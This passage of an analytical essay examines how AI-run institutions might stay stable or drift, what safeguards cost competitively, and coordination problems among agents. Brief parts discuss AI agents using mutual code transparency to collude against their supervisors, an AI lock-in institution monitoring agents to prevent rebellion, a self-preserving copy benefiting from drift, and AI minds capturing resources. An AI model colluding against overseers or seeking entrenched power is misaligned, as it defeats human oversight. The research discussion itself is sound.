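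The same mathematics applies to physical survival. Anything with a fixed chance of disappearing in each period will eventually disappear, but Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, show that an entity that copies itself to independent locations can have a chance of surviving forever even if the number of copies grows only logarithmically with time. In a simplified case, each copy has a 10 percent chance of destruction per period, and the survivors replace any losses. With six copies in period 1,000 and twelve in period 1,000,000, the chance of losing all of them at once is 1/*t*² in both periods, where *t* is the period number.

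Copies protect against accidents much better than against defection, because each new copy is one more agent that might defect. They also don't protect against a mistake they all make. Eubanks (2008) distinguishes two ways to survive, "being many or being smart", and argues that a singular subject such as a civilization has to rely on being smart. A singleton has only one top-level policy, even if it has many copies of its records and machines.

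Few founders need forever. A fixed risk of one in a billion per year gives a 99.9 percent chance of lasting a million years, although only 37 percent for a billion. *AGI and Lock-in* makes its main claim about such finite periods. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by advanced AI and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions. The claim rests on several assumptions:

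- AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.
- The institution can produce any number of agents that reliably share its goals.
- It starts with uncontested military and economic dominance and tries to keep it.
- It does not meet an alien civilization of comparable strength.

Given these assumptions, the study makes a fairly good case that the institution could survive outside threats. Ord estimates the existential risk to humanity from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that were the only risk, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years. AI systems should do better, because they don't catch diseases or need crops, and they could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid blocked the sun. To prevent rebellion, the institution could in principle assign one loyal agent to watch each person or agent whose loyalty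 was uncertain, though the study suggests that much less monitoring would be enough. Hanson expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, and the study also puts first contact billions of years away, so neither estimate is a reason to doubt that the institution could last for millions of years.

The study expresses less confidence that the agents would stay loyal. It identifies no credible objection to total stability, but it offers no argument that rules out every source of drift. It expresses the most confidence in stability lasting millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve that by stopping all progress. Leaving aliens aside, it concludes that a society stable for a trillion years is more likely than not possible, but it does not predict that anyone will build one.

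Goal-stable agents are loyal by assumption, but the study gives much less attention to the structures around them than to their loyalty. Most of its precautions are meant to detect agents whose values have changed. A dominant institution could pass all those tests while dividing its money among clinics by the number of patients they treat, and it could continue for a very long time because no rival could force it to stop.

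## What the safeguards cost in competition

Any organization short of a singleton has to compete with rivals that might not use surveys, quotas or inspections. Whether its safeguards last depends on how much they slow its growth, and for how long.

### The growth gap

The competitive cost of a safeguard is the growth or power an organization gives up, relative to its rivals, by adopting it. The simplest way to measure it is as a gap between growth rates. Suppose a coalition with safeguards grows at the rate *g* − *c*, and its rivals grow at the rate *g*. If the two sides start with resources S₀ and U₀, then after *t* years

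S/U = (S₀/U₀) e^(−*ct*).

The growth that both sides share cancels out, so the odds depend only on the starting point, the gap *c* and the time.

A coalition that starts with 99 percent of all resources has 99 times as much as everyone else combined. That ratio falls to 1, and the coalition's share to half, after ln(99)/*c* years, which is about 460 years if the gap *c* is one percentage point a year. Starting with 99.9 percent would add only about 230 years.

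Faster growth shortens these times. Shulman considers economies of emulations that double every few weeks. If an economy doubles every month and the safeguards reduce the growth rate by 1 percent, the gap in growth rates is about 0.083 a year, and the coalition falls to half in about 55 years.

Growth in that example would have to stop long before the 55 years were up, however. By then the economy would have doubled more than 660 times and reached about 10²⁰⁰ times its original size, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If growth stopped after the rivals had grown 10⁴⁰-fold, a figure chosen only for illustration, the coalition would still hold 97.5 percent. So losing 1 percent of its growth rate is unlikely to ruin a dominant coalition while the economy is growing. The danger could return once growth stops, because organizations can still take resources from each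 other when the total is fixed. The same formula then describes how quickly the odds change.

Larger costs matter much sooner. If one country's economy doubles every four weeks and another's every five, the first will have grown six times as much as the second after a year. Shulman expects that other nations might abandon their restrictions on emulations to avoid falling behind.

The formula also assumes that the gap stays constant. Assadi suggests that it often hasn't in recent history, because technology has changed so quickly that a practice suited to one period has had little time to displace the alternatives before the next began. For example, many countries have survived despite restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which is probably a competitive disadvantage. If technology stops changing, the same small disadvantage could last long enough to matter.

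### Costs that compound and costs that don't

A one-off cost reduces an organization's resources but not its growth rate. If the 99 percent coalition gave up half its resources to set up its safeguards, its share would fall to 98 percent and stay there. If the safeguards instead made it grow one percentage point a year more slowly than its competitors, its share would fall to 98 percent in 69 years and keep falling.

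Whether a cost compounds depends on what the organization would otherwise have done with the money. Suppose the foundation grows 5 percent a year by investing its whole surplus in new offices. If it spends a tenth of the surplus on inspections every year, it grows only 4.5 percent, and the difference compounds. If it would otherwise have spent the inspection money on a new headquarters that didn't help it cure anyone or open offices, the inspections don't slow its growth.

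A delay can set a coalition back once or make it fall further behind each year. Suppose a panel reviews every new method for a year before the coalition adopts it, while growth continues with the methods already approved. The coalition then stays one year behind its rivals. In an economy that grows 5 percent a year, this lowers its share from 99 to 98.9 percent. In an economy that doubles every month, one year is twelve doublings, and the same review lowers its share to 2.4 percent. Even a one-time setback can therefore be fatal if the review takes long compared with the doubling time.

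The competitive disadvantage is greater if growth has to wait for the review. If offices double in number every 30 days and each round of copying must stop for a one-day check, the doubling time rises to 31 days. That delay would bring the coalition down to half in about 17 years, if growth could continue that long. Inspectors who work while the offices are growing avoid the delay, though they will sometimes find a fault only after it has spread.

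| Safeguard | Main cost | When the cost compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenched constitution | Slower change | If the rules permanently forbid a method that rivals use to grow |
| Mutual monitoring, testing and resets | Duplicated work, and learning lost in resets | If the organization would otherwise invest the same effort in growth |
| Limits on copying successful structures | Lost innovation | If good structures never spread, or if each round of copying waits for approval |
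| Refusal to deal with deviants | Lost trade | While many possible partners are deviants |
| Central coordination | Delay while the center decides | If growth has to wait for the center and some rivals remain outside its control |

### Safeguards that might pay for themselves

The gap can also be negative, meaning that the coalition grows faster than its rivals. If it grew one percentage point faster per year, it would rise from 1 percent of resources to half in 460 years.

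Shulman describes several ways loyal copies could be more productive than self-concerned ones. An organization could save an emulation at its most alert, start a copy whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy afterward. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than an hour. He calls such gains a "one-time flat multiplier", but they would compound if the organization invested the extra output in more hardware.

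He expects even more from repeated improvement. An organization could train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them, and use the best to build the next generation. Loyal copies could also agree to limit their numbers, which would keep a better-trained version scarce enough to earn back its training costs without relying on courts to stop piracy.

These gains are a good reason to expect loyal groups to outcompete selfish individuals, but they are weaker evidence of how much safeguards disadvantage an organization. A rival foundation staffed by equally loyal copies would get the same gains without having to run inspections. The fair comparison is between two organizations that differ only in their safeguards. Training each generation from the copies that score best is itself a source of drift, so an organization that relied on it would need trials and quotas more.

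Safeguards can still help an organization compete if outsiders value them. Suppose medicine makers sell on credit only to organizations they can inspect, and the credit adds half a percentage point to the foundation's growth. If the inspections slowed its growth by 0.3 points, the foundation would still grow 0.2 points faster than a rival that refused them. This works only if partners care about the organization's purpose, or at least want to know what it will do next.

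### Growing first and spending later

If a goal can be postponed, patient agents can also reduce their competitive disadvantage by growing as fast as their rivals now and spending resources on the goal later.

Imagine two civilizations that start to settle an empty universe at the same time. One only wants to spread, and the other eventually wants to fill its territory with happy lives. The second civilization's probes need one extra instruction to start creating those lives once nothing is left to settle. A probe must already carry vast amounts of technical data, so the instruction adds almost nothing to its weight. If it slows the probe by one part in a trillion, it will be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years.

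The expansion of the universe puts all but a limited number of galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race ends before that small handicap can add up. In an endless universe, it would eventually be decisive. Error correction makes it unlikely that the instruction will change by accident on the way.

The argument is convincing for goals whose value doesn't depend on when they are achieved. It is much less convincing for the foundation, since a villager who falls ill this year can't wait until the next century for treatment. It also covers only the cost of pursuing the goal, and the foundation would still have to pay for safeguards to ensure that an organization built for growth would one day do something else.

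### Burning the cosmic commons

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) developed the main model of how competition could consume everything. Hanson was trying to predict how colonists would behave at the edge of an expanding wave of settlement, but he suggested that companies colonizing "spaces of possible concepts and designs" might go through a similar process.

In his model, colonists send out seeds, which are craft that can start a new colony. A seed lands at an oasis, such as a star, and builds up resources there until the colony can launch seeds of its own. Many seeds fail on the way. The average number of seeds that one colony delivers to the next region is

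G = R/(CA),

where R is what the colony has available for seeds when it launches them, C is the cost of each seed, and A is how many it must launch for one to survive the trip. R increases the longer the colony waits, C increases if the seeds are faster or tougher, and A increases with distance.

Suppose a colony waits until it can send out 1,000 seeds, and 1 in 100 survives, so it founds ten new colonies. A rival could leave much earlier with only 100 seeds. It would found just one colony on average, but its descendants would get ahead and have first choice of oases. As long as G, the average number of new colonies founded from each oasis, is greater than 1 at the front, some colony can give up part of its surplus for speed. The process stops when G equals 1. Colonists who keep anything back for other purposes fall behind, so those at the front have nothing left over.

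Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. It depends on several conditions:

- Colonists differ in their values, or their values can change.
- Each colony can choose its own strategy.
- Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so the first to land gets the oasis.
- The race has gone on long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

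Agents with stable goals don't change their values, but different lineages may have had different values from the start. One lineage that cares only about speed is enough to begin the race.

The last condition is more doubtful. Hanson's colonists make many short trips, which gives selection many generations to act on. *Space races* contrasts this with a model of long-range settlement that uses limited resources and takes only a few generations. Selection would then have much less opportunity to remove the slower strategies, although *Space races* also cautions that competition within a species might lead it to settle differently. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) claims only that there is at least a 5 percent chance that a similar set of assumptions will apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years.

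### Different goals, the same conduct

Selection at the front acts on what colonists do, regardless of their goals. A goal-stable agent can stay there by matching a rival that values only speed, leaving each oasis as early and using as few resources for anything else. It keeps its goal, but an observer would see no difference between its behavior and the rival's.

The same could happen to the foundation if it followed a faster-growing rival into the towns, intending to return to the villages once it was strong enough. This would be forced conduct rather than drift, but the villagers would get no treatment from either organization for a century. The agents' intention to return might be all that remained of the foundation's original purpose.

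The purpose matters only if the postponed spending eventually comes, and it might not. Suppose the foundation can cure 100 people with its money today, or invest the money at 5 percent and cure 105 next year. If it counts every cure equally, whenever it happens, it should wait. But it will face the same choice every year, so if it keeps following this reasoning, it will never cure anyone, even if its goal stays the same.

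In the example of the two civilizations, the waiting ends because the reachable galaxies run out. Hanson's later essay allows lineages to use some resources for other purposes even earlier. Colonists who have fallen far behind the front have little chance of catching up, so selection works only weakly against a lineage that diverts a tiny fraction of its resources there, and the lineage can remain competitive at the front for a long time. Hanson also assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with fewer resources than an invader would need, so the first settlers could keep what they hold. The state of a region long after the front has passed would then depend mainly on which early colonists chose to stay and what they wanted.

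This supports the patient strategy, but also shows how much the strategy relies on defense. If attackers had the advantage, an organization that stopped growing to pursue its purpose could lose everything to one that kept growing. In a related discussion with Hanson, Wei Dai suggested that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions and leave their interiors untouched. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but thought somebody would have to work out a model to know.

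The foundation would have to choose its own stopping point in advance and entrench it, because an ordinary economy has no last galaxy to end the race. It could stop, for example, when the return on new offices falls below 1 percent. It could also keep a small part of its resources in the villages all along and accept slower growth than its rival. If the gap were a quarter of a percentage point a year and the two started level, the foundation would still have 44 percent of their combined resources after a century.

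### Firms that nobody can sell

Industrial foundations provide some human evidence about the competitive disadvantages of an entrenched purpose. They are independent nonprofits that own a business, usually under a charter that makes preserving the business their main aim. Bosch in Germany and Rolex in Switzerland are owned this way. The founder gives up ownership irrevocably, and no later generation can profit by selling the shares.

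*The Performance of Danish Foundation Owned Companies* (2023) lists three good reasons to expect foundation-owned firms to do badly: their owners have no personal profit incentive, they may be unable to spread their risks and so have higher costs of capital, and no outsider can threaten to take them over if they perform poorly.

Foundation-owned firms still seem to survive well. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, compared 394 Danish foundation-owned firms with tens of thousands of other Danish companies, using data from 2003 to 2012. They estimated that 30 percent of the foundation-owned firms survive past age 40, versus 10 percent of the others.

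Much of that difference may come from how firms become foundation-owned. A typical founder might set up the foundation some 30 years after starting the company, so companies that fail early never become foundation-owned. The researchers point this out and also compare only firms that reached age 30. Of these, 30 percent of the foundation-owned firms were gone by age 60, compared with 80 percent of the others.

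The study counts a firm as gone whether it closes after a bankruptcy, a merger or a takeover, so owners committed to never selling will almost automatically look better. Founders may also choose foundation ownership for companies that were already stable. When the researchers accounted for size, profits and industry, foundation-owned firms were less likely to disappear than firms in general, but not significantly less likely than family-owned ones. *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) adds that grants from nine industrial foundations helped fund the research.

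Cautious finance is one plausible cause of their survival. After the same adjustments, the share of assets that the foundation-owned firms financed with their own money was 11 percentage points higher, which helps a firm get through a bad year but can limit how fast it expands. But they were quicker than family firms to part with managers after a loss. This combination is useful for a safeguard because it keeps the firm's ownership fixed without protecting its managers.

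Survival is not the same as keeping up, however. A firm can last for a century while its share of the market shrinks to almost nothing. The evidence on returns is mixed:

- *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) reviews research from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States. It concludes that the model is financially sustainable but needs a climate of good governance "that cannot be taken for granted".
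- Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, a business school's account of a talk by Thomsen, describes a study of 318 listed firms from 2000 to 2020. Those controlled by foundations were more profitable than family-owned and investor-owned firms of similar size in the same industries.
- *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* compares such firms with matching family firms and finds somewhat weaker financial performance.

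Profits also don't determine how fast a firm grows. Slides from Copenhagen Business School's Center for Corporate Governance cover 121 large foundation-owned companies between 2004 and 2008. The average return on assets was 10.0 percent where the foundation held at most a quarter of the seats on the company's board, and 5.8 percent where it held more. But the companies with the higher returns grew by 7.5 percent and the others by 9.5 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The figures suggest that the design of a safeguard can affect its cost, though foundations may just interfere less in more profitable companies. The slides also suggest that a foundation can be too distant from its company to know what is happening in it, which would be a serious weakness in a safeguard against drift.

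The comparison with the founders in this story is weakest when it comes to purpose. Most industrial foundations exist to preserve a company, so whatever helps the company survive also serves the purpose. The disease foundation has a purpose beyond its own survival, and may have to give up growth to achieve it. The Danish firms show that owners can give up the right to sell without ruining a business, but not that a business can keep paying for something its competitors ignore.

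### When resistance to change is an advantage

A safeguard that slows change might even help an organization survive. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in the 1970s and 1980s that selection can favor organizations that resist changing their basic structure. Customers and partners value reliable performance, which depends on doing things much the same way each time. Reorganization is also dangerous in itself, because a change in one unit forces changes in others. While these spread, the organization puts its effort into rearranging itself and misses other opportunities.

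In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) turned part of this theory into a theorem, which states that the median level of inertia rises over time in a closed population, one that no new organizations enter. This can happen without any organization becoming more rigid. Suppose half the organizations never reorganize and have a 2 percent chance of failing each year, while the other half reorganize often and have a 4 percent chance. After 50 years, the organizations that never reorganize make up 74 percent of the survivors.

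The theorem is derived from assumptions, so it doesn't measure how large the effect is in any real industry. New organizations can also enter most real populations, and they may bring better methods that the old ones are too rigid to adopt. Hannan and colleagues conclude that selection for inertia is stronger where organizations are intricate and their structure is opaque. Digital organizations may be very intricate, but they could also test a reorganization on a copy of a whole office before carrying it out. As they get better at foreseeing the consequences of a change, they gain less by avoiding it.

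Like entrenchment and exact copying, inertia protects bad structures as well as good ones. It would have kept the disease foundation in the villages if it had set in before the first reorganization, but in the towns if it had set in after the fiftieth.

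## Whether goal-stable agents would choose these safeguards

An organization may be able to afford a safeguard and still not adopt one. The argument that goal-stable agents would adopt safeguards has four premises:

1. The agents want to achieve their goals.
2. They foresee that their organizations will drift and that this will get in the way.
3. Some safeguard would cost them less than the loss they expect from drift.
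4. They can adopt it together.

The argument applies only to agents whose goals the founding purpose serves. Its first premise looks the safest, since agents that protect their own goals should want organizations that serve those goals. But the founding purpose may not serve every member's goal. A copy that wants above all to keep running, for example, may gain from the drift.

Agents that understand selection can expect some drift in any organization that copies its most successful parts. To decide on a safeguard, they also need to estimate how fast their own organization will drift and how much they will lose, which is harder. The foundation's agents missed the drift for fifty reorganizations, even though they never forgot their purpose.

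*AGI and Lock-in* gives two reasons to think that many agents would find stability worth its economic cost. An economy run by advanced AI could be extremely rich, so an agent whose wants are easy to satisfy would give up little by spending some of its wealth on stability. An agent that always wants more, and doesn't care when it gets it, should mainly want somebody to use the resources of the far future well, so long-term stability is essential to it. The paper describes agreement with other actors as a much larger obstacle than economic cost. Most of the difficulty is indeed with the fourth premise.

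### Fifty organizations

Suppose fifty organizations each have 100 units of resources and will lose 30 of them to drift. Drifted methods spread among them through a shared manual. An organization can spend 2 units on a safeguard that keeps its own drifted methods out of the manual. If all fifty adopt it, none of them loses anything to drift. Each adoption prevents an equal share of the loss, so it saves every organization 0.6 units, including those that haven't adopted the safeguard.

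If the agents share a goal, each organization adopts the safeguard. Doing so takes 2 units and saves 0.6 units in each of fifty places, or 30 in all. The organization doesn't need a promise from the others, because adopting is worthwhile whatever they do.

If each organization values only its own resources, it declines, because it would give up 2 units and get back 0.6. The table shows what one organization ends up with.

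| | It adopts | It doesn't adopt |
|---|---|---|
| All 49 others adopt | 98 | 99.4 |
| None of the others adopts | 68.6 | 70 |

In both rows, an organization is 1.4 units better off not adopting, so all fifty decline and each ends up with 70 units instead of 98. This is free-riding, since each leaves adoption to the others. With fewer than fifteen organizations, each would get back more than the 2 units it puts in and would adopt out of self-interest.

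Agents don't have to share a goal completely to adopt these safeguards. An organization would adopt them even if it valued a unit held by another organization at only 5 percent of a unit of its own, because the 29.4 units it saves for the others would then be worth almost 1.5 units to it. But a shared goal may be too weak to motivate agents who also have other goals. Bostrom imagines a million people who all want minds with valuable experiences to exist in the distant future. Each knows that one person's contribution will hardly affect this, so each spends their money on something else.

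The example assumes that benefits grow linearly with the number of adopters. If the safeguard worked only once forty organizations had adopted it, an agent with a shared goal would save nothing by adopting alone, and it might hold back if it expected the others to do so, like the clinic and the supply depot that were both stuck in town. It would need assurance that enough others would adopt the safeguard, but it wouldn't need a reward for adopting it too.

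The example also leaves out growth. Suppose the safeguard uses 2 percent of resources every year, and the organizations would otherwise have invested them. If drift wastes a constant 30 percent, an organization with the safeguard has fewer resources serving its purpose after 18 years than it would have had without it, because 0.98¹⁸ is slightly less than 0.70. If drift instead takes another 3 percent every year, the safeguard remains worthwhile for as long as the organization lasts. So even agents with a shared goal have to compare the speed of drift with the growth they give up. An outside rival that starts as large as all fifty organizations combined and keeps investing the 2 percent would be twice their size after 35 years.

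Self-interested organizations in a growth race have even less reason to adopt the safeguards. An organization that cares only about its size relative to its rivals gains nothing from the 0.6 units, because every rival also receives them, so adopting leaves it 2 units behind.

### Why agreement can fail when everyone would gain

The fifty could sign a pact under which nobody adopts unless everybody does. An organization that refused would then get 70 units instead of 98, so each has a reason to sign. But if one refuses anyway, the other 49 can call the pact off and get 70 each, or go ahead without the holdout and get 97.4 each. If the holdout expects them to go ahead, it refuses and gets 99.4. Others may refuse for the same reason, and the pact could shrink to four organizations and still benefit its members, since each would give up 2 units and gain 2.4. But four would prevent only 8 percent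 of the loss.

People seem less willing than this to go ahead without a holdout. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009), players in small groups decided whether to join an institution that would make its members contribute to a common project. Those who joined then voted on whether to set it up. Players often voted down an institution that somebody had stayed out of, even when it would have earned them money, and most of the institutions they set up included everyone. Their dislike of free riders made the threat to vote the institution down believable. Agents that recalculate their interests at every step would lack this advantage.

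Assadi discusses two other reasons why rational agents with different goals can fail to reach a bargain that would help them both. One is private information. Suppose a lineage would gain 10 units if its neighbor accepted inspections, and offers to pay for them. Inspections would cost the neighbor either 2 units or 8, with equal probability, and only the neighbor knows which. An offer of 8 always succeeds and leaves the lineage with a gain of 2. An offer of 2 succeeds half the time and leaves a gain of 8, which is 4 on average. So the lineage offers 2, and half the time they reach no agreement, although a price of 9 would have left both better off. The lineage can't rely on the neighbor to report its cost, because the neighbor would say 8 in either case.

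Proof might settle the matter, but providing it can be dangerous. In Assadi's example, a country that proved its nuclear forces would survive an attack would also help an enemy plan one. He suggests that cryptography may eventually let agents prove a single fact without revealing anything else.

The other reason is that the parties may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose two countries agree that one of them has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, so they divide the disputed resources 60 to 40 instead of fighting. The stronger country now has more resources and can make new demands. The weaker one may foresee this and refuse the deal. Stable goals don't help here, because a country that wanted all the resources before the deal will still want them all afterwards.

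Deposits can help hold organizations to their commitments. Assadi cites a proposal to make countries that sign environmental treaties put large sums in escrow and forfeit them if they break the treaty. Among the fifty organizations, breaking a promise to adopt saves 1.4 units, so a deposit of 1.5 would be enough if inspectors caught every violation. If they caught half, it would have to be more than 2.8. A deposit only deters signatories from breaking their promises, so an organization can still free-ride by never signing.

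Agents may also disagree about the pact's terms. Suppose one lineage wants the pact to define sickness by symptoms and another by blood tests. Each would accept the other's definition rather than have no pact, so each has a reason to hold out until the other gives in. Goal stability could prolong the dispute, since neither lineage's goals will change. If they disagree about facts, such as which definition better predicts deaths, a study could settle the dispute.

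### What transparent agents could do about it

Agents that can read each other's code may be able to make threats and promises that people can't. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined program equilibrium, which *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) explains with a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players get 2 units each if both cooperate. A player who defects gains 1 more unit and destroys 2 of the other player's. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, and if both defect they end up with 1 unit each.

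The players could instead submit programs that can read each other. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2 units. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the idea to McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988).

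The fifty organizations could each run a program that adopts the safeguard only if the other 49 run the same program. A holdout would know that its refusal would cancel the pact, because the other programs would not adopt the safeguard without it, even if doing so looked profitable. But a single difference in wording between the programs would also cancel the pact.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that can cooperate without being identical, because they look for proofs about what the other will do. One such program, DupocBot, defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, which created an obstacle to trusting one's successors but helps here. It can be proved from DupocBot's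 code that if there is a proof that the two copies cooperate, then they cooperate. By the theorem, such a proof exists, and the programs find it and act on it.

Transparency makes good agreements possible, but it doesn't ensure that agents reach them, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. In simulations, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* found that programs that could learn more about each other could sustain more cooperation, and that selection also produced more of it. The paper treats this as a danger because AI agents could use the same ability to collude against the people or systems that supervise them.

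A large group also has to decide how many holdouts to tolerate. If the fifty programs require unanimity, one organization can block the safeguard for all of them. If they require only 45 adopters, the safeguard can go ahead without five organizations. Those five get 97 units while the adopters get 95, so every organization would prefer to be one of the five.

### Voting rules that would win their own vote

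Agents already in one collective can adopt a safeguard by voting, but they can also vote to change the voting rule. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) call a voting rule self-stable if no alternative would get enough votes under the existing rule to replace it.

In one of their examples, ten voters will later vote on a change, but they don't yet know what it will be. Four are cautious, and each has a 1 percent chance of supporting it. The other six are eager, and each has a 99 percent chance of supporting it. The eager voters would like the change to need only four votes. If exactly four people support it, they are almost certainly all eager, so any one eager voter has about a two-thirds chance of being among them. By similar reasoning, the cautious voters would like it to need eight.

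Under simple majority rule, which requires six votes, the six eager voters can lower the requirement to four. But once four votes are enough, the four cautious voters can raise it again. Only requirements of seven or eight votes are self-stable. With eight, for example, the six eager voters want a lower requirement but don't have enough votes to change it.

Some groups have no self-stable rule at all. In another example, three of five voters want changes to need two votes, one prefers three, and one prefers four. If the rule is three votes, the three who prefer two can lower it. If the rule is two, the other two voters can raise it to three, so the rule could alternate between two and three forever.

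A separate rule for changing the voting rule can prevent this. Barberà and Jackson prove that majority rule for ordinary decisions, with unanimity required to change it, is self-stable in every group. Requiring two-thirds to change it is not always enough. A voting rule is especially fragile when it is easier to change than the things it governs. California used to require a two-thirds vote for school bonds, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, voters lowered it to 55 percent with 53.4 percent of the vote.

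In Barberà and Jackson's model, if an odd number of voters are all equally likely to support a change, as copies of one agent would be, majority rule is the only self-stable rule. The model also assumes that voters decide independently, which copies with the same briefing won't do. But copies that always vote alike would get the same result under any rule, so they would have no reason to change the rule.

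The model has a fixed set of voters, which is a more serious problem for the foundation. If copying adds new voters, a rule that is self-stable this year may not be self-stable next year. A self-stable rule is also not necessarily a good one. A rule that lets the town offices close the last village clinic could be self-stable once most voters work in town.

### Refusing a good reform for fear of the next one

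Agents may also reject a safeguard they would like to have, because of what it would let others do later. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012) analyze this in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*. In their simplest example, an elite rules through an absolute monarchy, but both the elite and the middle class would prefer a constitutional one. A constitutional monarchy, however, would give the middle class enough power to introduce full democracy, which the elite likes least. If the elite cares enough about the future, it keeps the absolute monarchy.

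The foundation's headquarters could face the same choice. Suppose it values its present control over the offices at 60 units a year. If auditors from another lineage could veto new templates, it would value that system at 80 units a year, because the auditors catch real mistakes. But the veto would give the auditors enough power to take over the foundation within a year, and headquarters values life under their control at only 40 units a year. It should refuse the auditors if it gives each year more than half the weight of the year before.

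Patience usually makes cooperation easier, but here it prevents a useful reform. Goal-stable agents that expect to run for centuries may be very patient, and therefore especially reluctant to take a first step when they can't control what follows. They could accept the auditors if an entrenched rule stopped the auditors from gaining further powers and everyone expected the rule to hold. They would also have much less to fear if the auditors shared the headquarters' goal, since the auditors would then want a takeover only if they thought it would cure more people.

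### Experiments on choosing institutions

Behavioral economists have tested whether people choose to join groups that can punish them. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let players choose repeatedly between two groups, each with a common project. Members could pay to punish or reward each other in only one of the groups. Most players avoided the group with sanctions at first, but 92.9 percent were in it by the end.

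Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, repeated the experiment with language models. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's project. The contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group's members. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend 1 token to take 3 tokens from another member or give that member 1. Without sanctions, each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if all contributed everything and 40 if none contributed.

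| | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 92.9% in the final rounds | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 |

Models trained to reason at length before answering generally cooperated less. Choosing an institution did not guarantee cooperating in it. At its medium setting, o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions but then contributed little more than half its tokens. GPT-4o joined almost every time but practically never punished anyone, and Llama gave about one punishment for every 17 rewards, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. All these models are now old, and they differed so much from one another that little can be inferred about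 what current models would do.

Sanctions may also not help agents that didn't choose them. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) added a punishment stage to a similar game. This raised people's contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens, but language-model agents' contributions fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, regardless of model size. The paper attributes the drop to the cost of punishing, since renaming the sanction did not remove the effect.

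The human result is fairly good evidence that self-interested agents can come to accept a safeguard once they see that it benefits them. It is weaker evidence that they would foresee the benefit, because most players had to watch the alternative fail first. Agents would not get such quick feedback about drift that takes fifty reorganizations to become visible. Digital agents might get some of that feedback from simulations, if the simulations included whatever would cause the drift.

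Someone also has to pay for punishment, and others can free-ride on those who do. In *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (2010), Sigmund and colleagues use a mathematical model to compare two ways of organizing punishment. Players can punish free riders themselves, or they can pay into a punishment fund before the game begins. The fund exposes players who don't pay for enforcement, even when there is nobody to punish. If the fund also punishes those players, it prevails. Otherwise, punishment by individuals does better. Chassang's chains of enforcement unraveled because nobody checked whether farms followed the highest rule. A fund allows such a check because payments are visible while everyone is still behaving well.

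### Reasons to refuse a safeguard

Agents that could agree on a safeguard could still be right to reject it, for example because drift may be too slow to matter. In the two-template example, the average loss of village work is about 2.4 percent over the first 10 rounds and 10 percent over 50 rounds. A safeguard that took up 5 percent of all work would be a waste for a foundation that expected to finish its job in 10 rounds, but worthwhile for one that expected to need 50.

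Agents may also be unsure what their goal requires, even if they know it won't change. Suppose the founders can make their definition of sickness permanent. If the definition is right, the foundation will achieve 100 units of good, and if it is wrong, only 20. If they leave the definition open, they expect some drift and 90 units either way. They should make it permanent only if they are more than 87.5 percent sure that it is right. A rule that they can revise after careful review would be better than either choice if the review works.

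A safeguard can also give somebody power to misuse. If a central inspectorate would save the fifty organizations from drift but might seize everything they own, each has to choose between 98 units with the risk of a takeover and 70 units without it. They should refuse the inspectorate if the chance of a takeover is above about 29 percent. If the inspectorate is permanent, a takeover could happen at any time in the future, so even a small risk per year could add up to more than that.

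### Before anyone knows who will lead

Agents that value their own resources might still accept limits on power if they don't know who will end up with it. *Why even a civilisation of geniuses would still face capture*, an online essay, makes this argument about a society of equally brilliant artificial minds that want only to continue existing and improving. One of them gains a lead and builds on it until it dominates the resources they all need. Its intelligence doesn't stop it, because it can foresee the damage but pass most of it on to the others. But the minds could agree beforehand to limit whichever of them ends up on top, since any of them might be among the losers.

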